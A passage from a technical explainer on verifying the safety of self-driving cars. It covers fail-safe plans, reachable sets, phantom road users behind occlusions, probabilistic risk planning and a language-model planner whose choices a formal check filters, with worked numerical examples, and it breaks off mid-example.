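5. If the path fails, or the check doesn't finish in time, the car continues on the old one. It needs no new proof, because the old prediction already covered whatever the others have done since. *Assumption: the stored plan is intact and the controller can still carry it out.*
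6. The old path ends in a state where the car can remain. *Assumption: this state stays safe indefinitely.*

Either way, the car enters the next cycle with a safe plan, so the argument repeats for as long as it drives.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff keep the stored plan in redundant memory, so the car can still stop safely if the computer that makes new plans fails.

The last assumption is easy to get wrong, since a car stopped halfway through a left turn is not in a safe state. Pek and Althoff call a state "invariably safe" if the car can stay safe from then on indefinitely. A moving car can also be in such a state if it is far enough behind the vehicle in front.

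### Two cars in one lane

How far is far enough? If the car in front can brake at least as hard as the one behind, the distance that Pek and Althoff require is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b},$$

where $v$, $a$ and $\delta$ are the following car's speed, braking rate and reaction delay, and $v_b$ and $a_b$ are the front car's speed and hardest braking. It is the following car's stopping distance minus the front car's.

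Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s. The following car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance is then $3 + 22.5 - 14.1 = 11.4$ metres.

The following car measures a gap of 22 metres, accurate to 0.5 metres, and a front-car speed of 15 m/s, accurate to 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the gap is 21.5 metres and the front car, travelling at 14.5 m/s, stops within 13.1 metres. The following car therefore has 34.6 metres in which to stop. Because it plans in half-second cycles, its stopping distance must include the distance it covers before it can switch to a new plan.

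| Time | Plan for the next half second | Distance needed to stop | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Accelerate at 2 m/s², then brake | 36.6 m | 34.6 m | Rejected |
| 0 s | Hold speed, then brake | 33.0 m | 34.6 m | Accepted |
| 0.5 s | Hold speed, then brake | 33.0 m | 27.4 m | Rejected |
| 0.5 s | Stored plan: brake now | 25.5 m | 27.4 m | Carried out |

The last two rows assume that the front car actually braked as hard as it could from the start. By the second cycle it has slowed to 11 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. The following car can no longer verify that holding its speed is safe, so it carries out the braking it had already verified and stops about 3 metres behind the front car.

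A car can sometimes wait longer to swerve than to brake. With the 3.5-metre lane and the steering limits that Pek and Althoff used, a car needs about 1.24 seconds to move into the next lane. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² during that time and the car behind holds its speed, the gap between them shrinks by 6.1 metres. A gap of 6.1 metres is therefore enough to swerve if the next lane is free, while braking needs 11.4 metres.

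A car can be legally safe and still be in a serious crash. Suppose that in this case the front car runs into a stationary queue and stops dead, much more abruptly than if it had braked at 8 m/s². The following car then hits it at about 10.5 m/s. Pek and Althoff would not hold the following car accountable, because the front driver broke traffic rules by crashing into the queue.

### From recorded traffic to a test car

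Althoff and Dolan tested their method on a Cadillac research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. They used it to verify a double lane change, and when the car drove the manoeuvre, its measured heading and position closely matched their model. They showed that a computer could check a realistic model of a car while the car was moving.

Pek and colleagues extended the approach to city streets in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the team built a virtual test environment from data collected on drives through Munich, and the software looked three to six seconds ahead. Inverse reported that the test situations included a left turn at a busy junction and a pedestrian crossing illegally. In one test, the team used a planner that did not account for other traffic. The car still followed only safe paths, because the check rejected the unsafe ones.

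This is good evidence that the check doesn't rely on a competent planner. But the result, like those for the shields in the small grid worlds, could not show how often the proof's assumptions fail in reality.

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, which avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a car in its lane, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian whose walking the researchers had simulated. Verification in these three cases took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds, respectively.

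### Checking a language model's decisions

The proof holds for any planner, so the planner can be a language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents one such system, SanDRA, in which the model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three decisions. Each decision combines a speed choice, such as "accelerate", with a lane choice, such as "follow lane".

SanDRA translates each decision into a logical formula. For example, "stop" becomes a requirement that the car's speed eventually reach zero, within measurement error, and stay there. It then computes all the states the car could reach while obeying the formula and staying clear of other road users. If this set becomes empty before the end of the time horizon, the car can't carry out the decision safely. SanDRA takes the highest-ranked decision whose set never becomes empty, and uses a fail-safe manoeuvre if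 there is none.

In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. SanDRA rejected this because the set became empty after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second option, changing lanes at a constant speed. The third, slowing down and staying in lane, avoided a collision but failed once Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it made a fail-safe stop.

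SanDRA over-approximates the set of states the car can reach, so the set may contain states that the real car can't reach. An empty set therefore proves that a decision is unsafe, but a set that never becomes empty doesn't strictly prove that a safe path exists. The lasting guarantee comes from the fail-safe path, which the system computes in parallel.

On a simulated motorway, Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent that also uses a language model. Each six-second run succeeded if the car didn't collide. The "likely motion" versions assumed other cars would hold their speed, while the "all motions" versions used reachable sets.

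| Driving system | Four lanes | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Time in fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – |
| SanDRA, likely motion | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 7% |
| SanDRA, likely motion and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all motions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all motions and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

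Collisions still happened when the car predicted only likely motion, and in the easiest traffic this did slightly worse than DiLu's unchecked decisions. The difference was three runs out of 30, which may be chance. Reachable sets prevented every collision, but the tests covered only a few seconds of driving from ten starting situations in each setting. Adding the traffic rules made the car brake much more often. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one in front, so it first had to fall back.

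The language model was the slowest part. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer and a small local model took 0.67 seconds, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. At 14 m/s, a car travels 78 metres while it waits for GPT-4o. Checking all twelve possible decisions without a language model was faster than querying either model. The check can make a language model's choices safe, but it remains to be shown that those choices are good enough to justify the delay.

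### Can the car finish the check in time?

Checking a plan takes longer when there are more road users nearby. A car may have a handful around it on one street and more than a hundred at a busy junction. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by starting with a crude prediction and refining it only where necessary.

Suppose a cyclist is 30 metres from the car's path and rides at no more than 8 m/s. The simplest model assumes the cyclist can change direction instantly, so after two seconds they could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 16 metres. The circle doesn't touch the path, so the car needs no better prediction for those two seconds. After four seconds the radius is 32 metres, and the circle overlaps the path. The car then computes a second set of possible positions with a limit on acceleration and, if necessary, a third that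 assumes the cyclist stays in lane. Each set contains every position the cyclist can really reach, so the cyclist must be in the area common to all of them. If the car runs out of time to compute the later sets, it has to use a larger area than necessary. It may then brake unnecessarily, but the area still includes the cyclist's actual position.

The car can also reuse predictions from the previous cycle, 0.1 seconds earlier. What it predicted then for the period between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds ahead now applies to the period between 0.9 and 1.0 seconds ahead. The car only needs to calculate the last 0.1 seconds of the new prediction, unless the road user has done something that contradicts the old assumptions.

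These methods and the stored plan answer the objection fairly well. On a drive through dense traffic near Munich, Pek and Althoff needed an average of 20.1 milliseconds for each prediction and 16.1 for each fail-safe plan. A car at 14 m/s travels about half a metre in the two times combined.

### Does the check make the car too cautious?

The car could hardly drive if it had to allow for everything other road users could physically do. Another car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction can move 4 metres sideways in one second, which is more than the width of a lane. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that it would then never be safe to pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road.

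Assuming that other road users obey traffic rules makes their reachable sets smaller. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that vehicles don't reverse in their lane, don't accelerate beyond a given speed and don't change into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the car drops that assumption for them and predicts a larger set. The car therefore predicts that an oncoming vehicle will stay on its own side of the road until it shows signs of leaving, by which time it may be too late.

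To measure how cautious the result is, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips over a 17-kilometre route and later checked the driver's actions as if a planner had proposed them. On the trip they report, which had the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). They judged 47 of these failures to be justified, more than half of them because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The other 54 were false alarms, or 0.87% of all checks. If the checks were evenly spaced over a trip of about 23 minutes, the false alarms would add up to about 12 seconds of unnecessary intervention. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

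About 61% of the false alarms occurred because the software did not account for who had priority. Krasowski's learning driver did not account for this either, so a better set of rules should help both systems. However, other drivers can break any rule that is added.

### What if the sensors miss someone?

The method does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses. The car computes no reachable set for them, finds no overlap and approves a path through the place where they are standing. Althoff and Dolan assume that such failures do not happen, as Stahl and colleagues did for their race car.

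Error bounds help when the car has seen a pedestrian but located them imprecisely. But the bounds may hold only with some probability, and Althoff and Dolan give 99.999% as an example. If the bounds had an independent 0.001% chance of failing in each of the 6,157 checks on the Munich trip, the chance of at least one failure would be 6%. Errors in successive checks are not independent, though, and most would do no harm.

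Uncertain sensing was also a practical problem on that trip, causing 38% of the justified interventions. Better detectors would reduce these interventions, but even a perfect detector would miss a child hidden behind a parked van.

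## How does a car allow for road users it cannot see?

A car can only keep clear of road users it has allowed for. To allow for those it cannot see, it places a hypothetical person or vehicle, called a phantom road user, in the hidden space and plans as though the phantom were real.

### Phantoms at the edge of view

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extended Althoff's reachable sets to vehicles that the car has never seen. In each planning cycle, their car does the following:

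1. It works out the boundary of the area it can see and marks every place where this boundary crosses a lane on its map.
2. It discards crossings that can't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet its route, on lanes that have to give way to it, and on lanes where traffic is driving away.
3. At each remaining crossing, it places one phantom vehicle. The phantom may be anywhere along the crossing, may point up to 22.5 degrees to either side of the lane's direction, and may have any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit.
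4. It computes everywhere the phantom could be at each later moment, and checks its own plan against that area as it would for a visible vehicle.

One phantom vehicle per lane is enough, because a vehicle further back would arrive later than one already at the edge of the car's view and driving at top speed. Randomly chosen phantoms would need less space but could not support a proof of safety, since the program might never pick the dangerous combination of position and speed.

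After $t$ seconds, a vehicle that starts at speed $v$ and can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction is inside a circle of radius $\tfrac12 at^2$ centred $vt$ ahead of its starting point. For a phantom, the car draws a polygon around the circles for all permitted speeds, headings and starting points. It then keeps only the part a vehicle could reach by following its lane without exceeding its maximum speed. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s, the phantom's maximum is 15.4 m/s, so it could be anywhere from the edge of view to 15.4 metres beyond it after one second, and up to 34.7 metres beyond it after 2.25 seconds, the prediction horizon in the tests.

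A car must assume an upper limit on the speed of hidden vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that assuming the worst possible speed in every hidden place makes a car far too defensive. If a car sees 60 metres along a main road and needs 3 seconds to join it, a hidden vehicle doing more than 20 m/s could always arrive before the car has joined. With a speed limit assumed, the car can approach slowly until it sees far enough to join safely.

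Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions, using a car with a target speed of 9 m/s and perfect perception within 50 metres. At a T-junction, a container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about 2 metres from the lane it was joining. Without phantoms, the car didn't slow down for the first 2.1 seconds. It then detected a vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, it slowed down in advance and stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, it could have joined after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h).

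The second test was a crossroads where a building hid the road on the right, which had priority. The car slowed down a lot but got across. Orzechowski and colleagues consider this appropriate for such a dangerous layout, and the real junction has traffic lights. In the third test, a passing vehicle also blocked the view, and the car slowed down even more. It had seen part of the hidden lane moments before, but it did not store what it had seen, so it still placed a phantom there.

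In all three tests, the car switched to its fail-safe manoeuvre even when nobody was hidden. The check kept it safe, but the planner had not slowed the car early enough to pass the check.

### What a phantom child would require

These phantoms appear only on lanes, so the car would still not allow for a child stepping out from behind a parked van. An engineer can add a phantom pedestrian there, but the car may then have to drive very slowly.

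Suppose the car passes the van with a sideways gap of $g$ metres between the van and the car's path. A child walking at 2 m/s crosses that gap in $g/2$ seconds. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $0.5v+v^2/10$ metres to stop. If the child appears when the car is at least that far away, the car can stop. If the child appears when the car is less than $vg/2$ metres away, the front of the car gets past before the child reaches its path. To leave no dangerous distance in between, the car needs

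$$0.5v+\frac{v^2}{10}\le\frac{vg}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\le 5g-5.$$

The car may drive at 10 m/s if the gap is 3 metres and at 5 m/s if it is 2 metres, but it may not pass at all if the gap is 1 metre. If the child could run at 4 m/s, a 3-metre gap would allow only 2.5 m/s. A more cautious calculation would also cover a child who runs into the side of the car.

On a narrow street, a car that must strictly guarantee safety may have to stop beside every parked van. It can avoid some of these stops by moving over, remembering what it has already seen, or accepting a small risk.

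### What the car remembers

A road user can only get into a space that was empty a moment ago by crossing its border. A car that remembers the empty space can therefore rule out most of it for a while. Let $H_k$ be the set of states in which a hidden road user might be at step $k$, and let $V_{k+1}$ be the states that the car can see at the next step. The update is

$$H_{k+1}=\mathcal{R}(H_k)\setminus V_{k+1},$$

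where $\mathcal{R}(H_k)$ contains everything that hidden road users could reach in one step. The car lets the hidden set grow and then removes whatever it can now see to be empty. This is the belief-support update from the start, applied to a street. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use a rule of this kind that also covers visible road users who go out of view.

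For example, a car waits to cross a side road and sees that the first 40 metres are empty. A truck then stops and hides everything beyond 10 metres. Vehicles on the side road drive towards the junction at no more than 10 m/s.

| Time | Road the car can see | Nearest hidden vehicle, without memory | Nearest hidden vehicle, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0–40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 0–10 m | 10 m | 30 m |
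| 2 s | 0–10 m | 10 m | 20 m |

If the car needs 1.5 seconds to cross, it can still go after 2 seconds, because a hidden vehicle would need at least 2 more seconds to arrive. Without memory, it would have to allow for a vehicle arriving after 1 second, so it would stay where it was. After 3 seconds, the benefit is gone, because the nearest hidden vehicle could be 10 metres away with or without memory.

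A car that remembers what it has seen can also put an upper limit on a hidden vehicle's speed. A vehicle that has stayed hidden in a 10-metre gap for a long time must have been almost stationary at some point. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², it can't come out faster than about 7.7 m/s.

However, all this takes computing time. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises one such method as inefficient when much of the area is hidden and the sensors have a long range, because the method tracks every possible hidden road user within that range.

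Learned planners can have a memory too. In the scene where SparseDrive planned a path that crossed a hidden road user's path, Papais's BeyondSight kept a hypothesis about where that road user was and left more room. This helps with someone the car has already seen, but not with a child who has been behind the van all along, because the car has no earlier observation of the child.

### Moving in order to see

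A driver stuck behind a truck often drops back a little and edges towards the centre line to look past it. This is active perception, which means choosing a movement partly for the view it will give. The movement carries some risk, so the driver should only make it if they can move back safely.

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, worked out when such a move is safe by treating it as a game. The car is the evader, and a hidden road user is the pursuer, who tries to cause a collision. The pursuer can see everything, and chooses where to start and how to move after learning the car's plan. A car that can escape this pursuer can also escape a real driver who is careless but not trying to hit it.

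The game has two stages. While the pursuer is hidden, the car has nothing to react to and has to commit to a path. Once the pursuer comes into view, both players can see each other and respond from moment to moment. Zhang and Fisac solve the second stage first, because its result determines what the car can risk in the first. They define two sets:

- The hidden set $\mathcal{H}(t)$ contains every state the pursuer could be in at time $t$ without having been visible to the car.
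- The danger zone $\mathcal{D}(t)$ contains every pursuer state from which the car could no longer be sure of escaping, even if it could see the pursuer.

Their theorem states that the car can stay safe if and only if it has a path that avoids all known obstacles and satisfies

$$\mathcal{H}(t)\cap\mathcal{D}(t)=\emptyset\quad\text{for all } t.$$

If the sets overlap at some time, the pursuer could be in the overlap, where the car cannot see it and a collision is already certain. If they never overlap, the pursuer has to come into view before entering the danger zone, and the car can still escape at that moment.

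Suppose a car is 25 metres from a crossroads and plans to drive through at 10 m/s. It would be in the junction between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds from now. It can see 30 metres of the crossing road, where vehicles drive at up to 15 m/s, so a hidden vehicle could reach the junction in 2 seconds. A method that requires the whole plan to avoid everywhere a hidden vehicle could go would reject this plan.

Zhang and Fisac's condition may allow the car to keep going. While the car is at least 10 metres from the junction, it can stop by braking at 5 m/s², so no vehicle on the crossing road is in the danger zone. At 8 metres it can no longer stop, and at its present speed it needs 1.8 seconds to get clear, so the danger zone is the nearest 27 metres of the crossing road. If the car can rule out a hidden vehicle in those 27 metres by then, it can safely keep going. If it sees a vehicle coming while it is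 still at least 10 metres away, it can stop.

The exact danger zone takes too long to compute while driving, so Zhang and Fisac use a larger one. They try a few escape manoeuvres, such as braking or accelerating as hard as possible, and find the states from which a pursuer could still catch the car. A pursuer counts as dangerous only if it could catch the car whichever of these manoeuvres the car made. Each manoeuvre also has to end somewhere the car can remain safe, which rules out stopping in the oncoming lane or in the junction.

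They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, against a baseline that avoided the whole reachable set of hidden traffic:

- On the approach to a blind summit, starting at 30 m/s, the car kept a higher speed than the baseline.
- At a T-junction 60 metres ahead, parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. In one run, the car saw another vehicle after 52 metres, established that it could get across first, and accelerated. In another run, it saw the vehicle after 45 metres and stopped. The baseline stopped before the junction every time and stayed there.
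- Behind a slow truck, the car first dropped back to see more and then pulled out. It held its speed beside the truck so that it could still return, and accelerated once it saw that the road ahead was clear. When an oncoming vehicle came into view earlier, the car went back behind the truck. The baseline never pulled out.

These results come from a handful of simulated runs with perfect perception. The baseline was also stricter than the verification cycle described earlier, which requires only the next part of the plan and its fail-safe manoeuvre to avoid the reachable sets. Some of the improvement would therefore probably disappear against a less strict baseline.

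The theorem covers only one hidden pursuer at a time. If there may be others, the car has to avoid their whole reachable sets. On a street with many parked vans, this would make it nearly as cautious as the baseline.

### Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst

In Orzechowski's tests, the planner drove on as usual until the safety check forced it to brake. Nyberg and colleagues aimed to fix this with a planner that accounts for what the check will require later. In each cycle, it builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next few seconds, stage by stage, and extends a branch only if the branch meets two conditions.

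The "hope" condition covers the expected course of events, in which visible road users do what is most likely and nobody new appears. The car's movement during the stage must not collide with theirs:

$$w_{\text{ego}}\cap w_{\text{seen}}=\emptyset.$$

The "prepare" condition covers everything else. From the end of the stage, the car must have a fallback manoeuvre that avoids every state that any road user, visible or hidden, could reach before the car is safe:

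$$w_{\text{ego}}^{\text{safe}}\cap w_{\text{env}}=\emptyset.$$

The first stage, which the car is about to drive, must itself also avoid every area that other road users could reach. The planner then keeps the lowest-cost branch in each speed band, extends those branches, and finally picks the one with the lowest total cost. If no branch remains, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle, so the induction proof for fail-safe planning also applies here.

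The car doesn't have to avoid every possible hidden road user along its whole path. It only needs a fallback at each stage, so it can plan as if the road were empty. The planner also predicts how much the car will see at each stage. If a branch of the plan would bring the car to a blind spot too fast to have a fallback there, the planner rejects that branch several seconds ahead.

The test was a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. It could see up to 50 metres at first, but only 15 metres once it was near the crest. It could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The formula used for the fog therefore applies. From 14 m/s the car needs

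$$0.2\times14+\frac{14^2}{10}=22.4\text{ metres}$$

to stop, which is more than the 15 metres it can see at the crest. Solving $0.2v+v^2/10=15$ gives a highest safe speed of about 11.3 m/s.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of their planner, both on an empty road and with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest. The first version, which used only the "hope" condition, stayed close to its target speed and could not stop in time for the hidden vehicle. At 15 m/s with 15 metres of clear road, a car with these brakes would hit the vehicle at about 10 m/s.

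The second version added a safety filter that allowed for hidden vehicles. The filter did nothing for the first two seconds and then braked the car hard, whether or not there was a hidden vehicle. This timing is roughly what the stopping distance implies, since a car at 14.5 m/s needs 24 metres to stop and has only that much visible road left after about 1.8 seconds. The car stopped just in time when there was a hidden vehicle. On the empty road, it accelerated rapidly after braking until the filter restricted it again.

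The third version used both conditions. It slowed down smoothly before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene, and it stopped in time for the hidden vehicle. The last two versions were both safe, but only the third would be comfortable to ride in or drive behind.

The experiment simulated one lane, with perfect perception and a road shape given to the car in advance. It shows that the planner can anticipate its own safety check in a simple case. Junctions, pedestrians and steering would make the tree larger. To handle imperfect perception, Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a thin strip along the edge of the visible area as hidden too. That would help with errors at the edge, but not with a pedestrian in plain view whom the detector misses.

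In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the car plan two paths instead of a tree, one to explore and one as a fallback. Both paths start with the same short segment, so the car can delay choosing between them. They tested this in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale robot car. However, they assume that hidden vehicles hold a constant speed, so one that accelerates could break the safety guarantee.

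### Driving by probability

Probabilistic methods make a car more cautious where hidden road users are more likely, which a guarantee against every possible phantom cannot do.

POMDP planning accounts for unseen road users most directly. Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, places phantom road users on roads, at crossings and at bus stops, and gives each a probability of appearing. The planner looks for the actions with the best expected result. In simulation, it drove less conservatively than earlier methods, and a more compact map of future occupancy made the computation ten times as fast.

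Suppose that passing a van slowly takes 3 seconds longer, and that the designer counts a collision as a loss of 10,000 seconds. If driving fast causes a collision once in 5,000 vans, the expected loss is $10{,}000/5{,}000=2$ seconds per van. This is less than 3 seconds, so the planner drives fast and will hit a child about once in every 5,000 vans. The designer can raise the penalty, but has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

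Nyberg and colleagues point out that planners which sample possible futures can also miss rare events. If a planner simulates 500 futures and the child steps out in one of every 5,000, there is a 90% chance that none of its simulations contains the child. The planner would then not slow down for the child, however high the penalty for a collision. Zhang also considers the safety guarantees of probabilistic planners insufficient and adds a separate safety checker.

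Another approach adds a penalty to plans that risk hitting hidden road users. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) build a risk field, a map in which the penalty rises near other road users, road markings and places where someone might be hidden. The planner weighs this penalty against progress. Van der Ploeg and colleagues compared this planner, which tracks hidden space as described above, with one that doesn't. In all three simulations, the car drove at no more than 5 m/s.

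| Hidden road user | With hidden space tracked | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at a junction | Slowed to 1.5 m/s and let it pass | Braked late and missed it by 0.2 m |
| Pedestrian between parked cars | Had cut its speed by 65% when the pedestrian appeared | Swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 m |
| Motorcycle behind a truck | Was stationary when it appeared 5.2 m away | Saw it 1.6 m away and hit it |

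A planner that treats risk as a penalty can always make some progress, whereas strict rules can leave it with no permitted path. But a penalty can be outweighed. Van der Ploeg and colleagues set the strength of the risk field at 1,300 for visible objects, 200 for road markings and similar features, and only 110 for space where someone might be hidden. They also assumed that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 0.84 m/s, exactly the speed of the pedestrian in the test, although a child can run several times as fast.

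A probabilistic certificate limits the risk instead of trading it against progress. A conventional safe set doesn't help when safety depends on a child the car can't see, because the car can't tell whether it is inside the set. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) therefore restricts the car's actions so that the probability of harm from hidden road users stays within a chosen tolerance. The restrictions are linear, so a controller can apply them quickly. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) shows how to derive such limits from observed statistics, so that a controller that looks only one step ahead can still keep the long-term risk within the tolerance.

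This is the strongest guarantee among the probabilistic methods, and it lets the car drive faster where hidden road users are rare. It still permits some accidents. If the statistics come from streets with few children, the true risk near a school may be well above the tolerance.

*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) argues that reachable sets are too conservative and that predicting the exact paths of hidden vehicles is too unreliable. It proposes learning a risk map from recorded traffic instead. Such a map should save time on ordinary roads, but the recordings contain few of the rare events that matter most.

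### A driver that learns to look

Reinforcement learning can teach a car to look before it proceeds. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (Jia, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Pad-AI, trained in simulated scenes where vehicles came out of hidden areas at varying times and speeds. Pad-AI receives the outline of the area it can see and chooses short manoeuvres, such as edging out or giving way. A safety check stops any manoeuvre that comes too close to another vehicle's predicted path.

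Jia and colleagues compared Pad-AI with three other methods over 100 runs in each of three scenes. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the car reached its goal, the share that ended in a collision, and the average speed in successful runs.

| Method | Slow truck ahead | T-junction | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hidden traffic | 63%, 37%, 12.3 m/s | 54%, 46%, 12.1 m/s | 23%, 77%, 11.7 m/s |
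| Reachable sets | 100%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 23%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 12%, 0%, 5.1 m/s |
| Zhang and Fisac's game | 100%, 0%, 9.4 m/s | 100%, 0%, 8.8 m/s | 67%, 33%, 10.5 m/s |
| Pad-AI | 100%, 0%, 9.5 m/s | 100%, 0%, 9.3 m/s | 100%, 0%, 7.1 m/s |

The method based on reachable sets never crashed, but it rarely got through the junctions. It reached its goal behind the truck only because it could follow the truck all the way. Pad-AI was much faster and also had no collisions.

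Zhang and Fisac's method did almost as well in the first two scenes, but the car crashed in a third of the runs at the crossroads, where several hidden vehicles could appear. Their theorem rules out collisions if its assumptions hold, so at least one must have failed in the test, most likely the assumption that there is only one hidden pursuer. Solving the game was also far too slow for real driving. On Jia and colleagues' desktop computer, planning took an average of 328 seconds around the truck and 9 to 19 seconds at the junctions, while Pad-AI took less than a tenth of a second.

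Pad-AI's zero-collision results don't guarantee safety, because zero collisions in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The hidden vehicles followed behaviour that the researchers had programmed, and the safety check used a neural network's prediction of where other vehicles would go rather than accounting for everything they could do. In the truck scene, the success rate fell by 23% when Jia and colleagues removed the safety check and by 42% when they removed the outline of the visible area. Pad-AI therefore depends heavily on information about which parts of the scene are hidden.

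## What happens when a car is wrong about other road users?

A car can allow for every road user it cannot see and still wrongly predict what a visible one will do. Suppose the car is on a main road and another driver, who has to give way, approaches from a side road. The car has incomplete information if it cannot predict whether she will stop, and incorrect information if it treats her stopping as certain and she drives on.

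Incomplete information is less dangerous than incorrect information because it can still include the truth. If the car does not know whether another driver will stop, its belief support (the set of outcomes it considers possible) contains both "she stops" and "she drives on", so the planner can prepare for both. If the car wrongly rules out that she will drive on, it may still have a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, but the verification covers only the case in which she stops.

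### Four things a car can get wrong

A car can be wrong about what another road user is, where they are, what they intend to do and what they believe about the car. Enlarging the reachable set helps with only some of these errors.

| Error about | Example | Does a larger reachable set help? |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | The car takes a cyclist for a pedestrian | Yes, if the set allows for the fastest type they might be |
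| Where they are | A pedestrian is half a metre nearer than measured | Yes, unless the detector missed them altogether |
| What they intend | A driver who seems to be waiting pulls out | Yes, if the set includes pulling out |
| What they believe about the car | A driver pulls out because she has not seen the car | Yes, if the plan does not rely on her reacting |

If the car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian who moves at no more than 2 m/s, it keeps clear of a circle with a radius of 4 metres after two seconds. At 8 m/s, the cyclist could be 16 metres away by then. The car can avoid this error by assuming the cyclist's maximum speed whenever it is unsure which of the two it has detected. However, a road user's type also determines which traffic rules apply, and keeping clear of a larger area doesn't make up for a missing rule, such as the duty to wait for the stopped school buses that Waymo's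 cars passed in Austin, Texas. The car's classification can also keep changing, as it did in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A car's errors about what other road users believe are easy to overlook because most drivers who see the car will brake for it. A planner that relies on this braking can merge into smaller gaps, but it puts the car at risk whenever the other driver is looking elsewhere.

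### Updating a belief about intent

Suppose that 1 in 10 drivers on the side road fails to yield. A driver who is not going to yield fails to slow down at a certain point with probability 0.9. A driver who is going to yield sometimes brakes late, so she fails to slow down there with probability 0.2. If the car sees that the driver has not slowed down, the probability that she will not yield becomes

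$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.27}\approx0.33.$$

The probability that she will not yield has more than tripled, although she is still twice as likely to yield as not. A second independent observation of the same kind would raise it to 0.69.

Now suppose that an engineer has set the initial probability of not yielding to zero. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0}{0.9\times0+0.2\times1}=0.$$

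A probability that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of observations, even if the driver is crossing the line at full speed. If it started at 1 in 1,000, five independent observations would raise it above one half.

Few engineers would deliberately give a behaviour zero probability, but leaving it off the list of behaviours the car considers has the same effect. If a driver does something unlisted, the update still divides all the probability among the listed behaviours. The car can then become very confident in whichever one fits the driver's actions best, even if it fits poorly.

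### Widening the forecast when the model fails

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, address this problem by having a robot estimate how well its model of a person is working. The model assumes that the person is heading for a goal and usually takes the better steps towards it. In position $x$, the person takes step $u$ with probability

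$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q(x,u)$ is higher for steps that lead to the goal by a shorter route. Researchers usually call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. At $\beta=0$, every step is equally likely, and at a large $\beta$, the person almost always takes the best one.

Fisac and colleagues reinterpret $\beta$ as confidence in the model. A person who walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about is perfectly rational, but the model predicts her badly. After each step, the robot updates its belief about $\beta$ by Bayes' rule:

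$$b'(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta}P(u\mid x;\hat\beta)\,b(\hat\beta)}.$$

For example, a pedestrian can step towards her supposed goal (value 0), sideways (−1) or away from it (−2). The robot initially gives $\beta=2$ and $\beta=0$ equal probability. The table shows what happens when she steps sideways twice.

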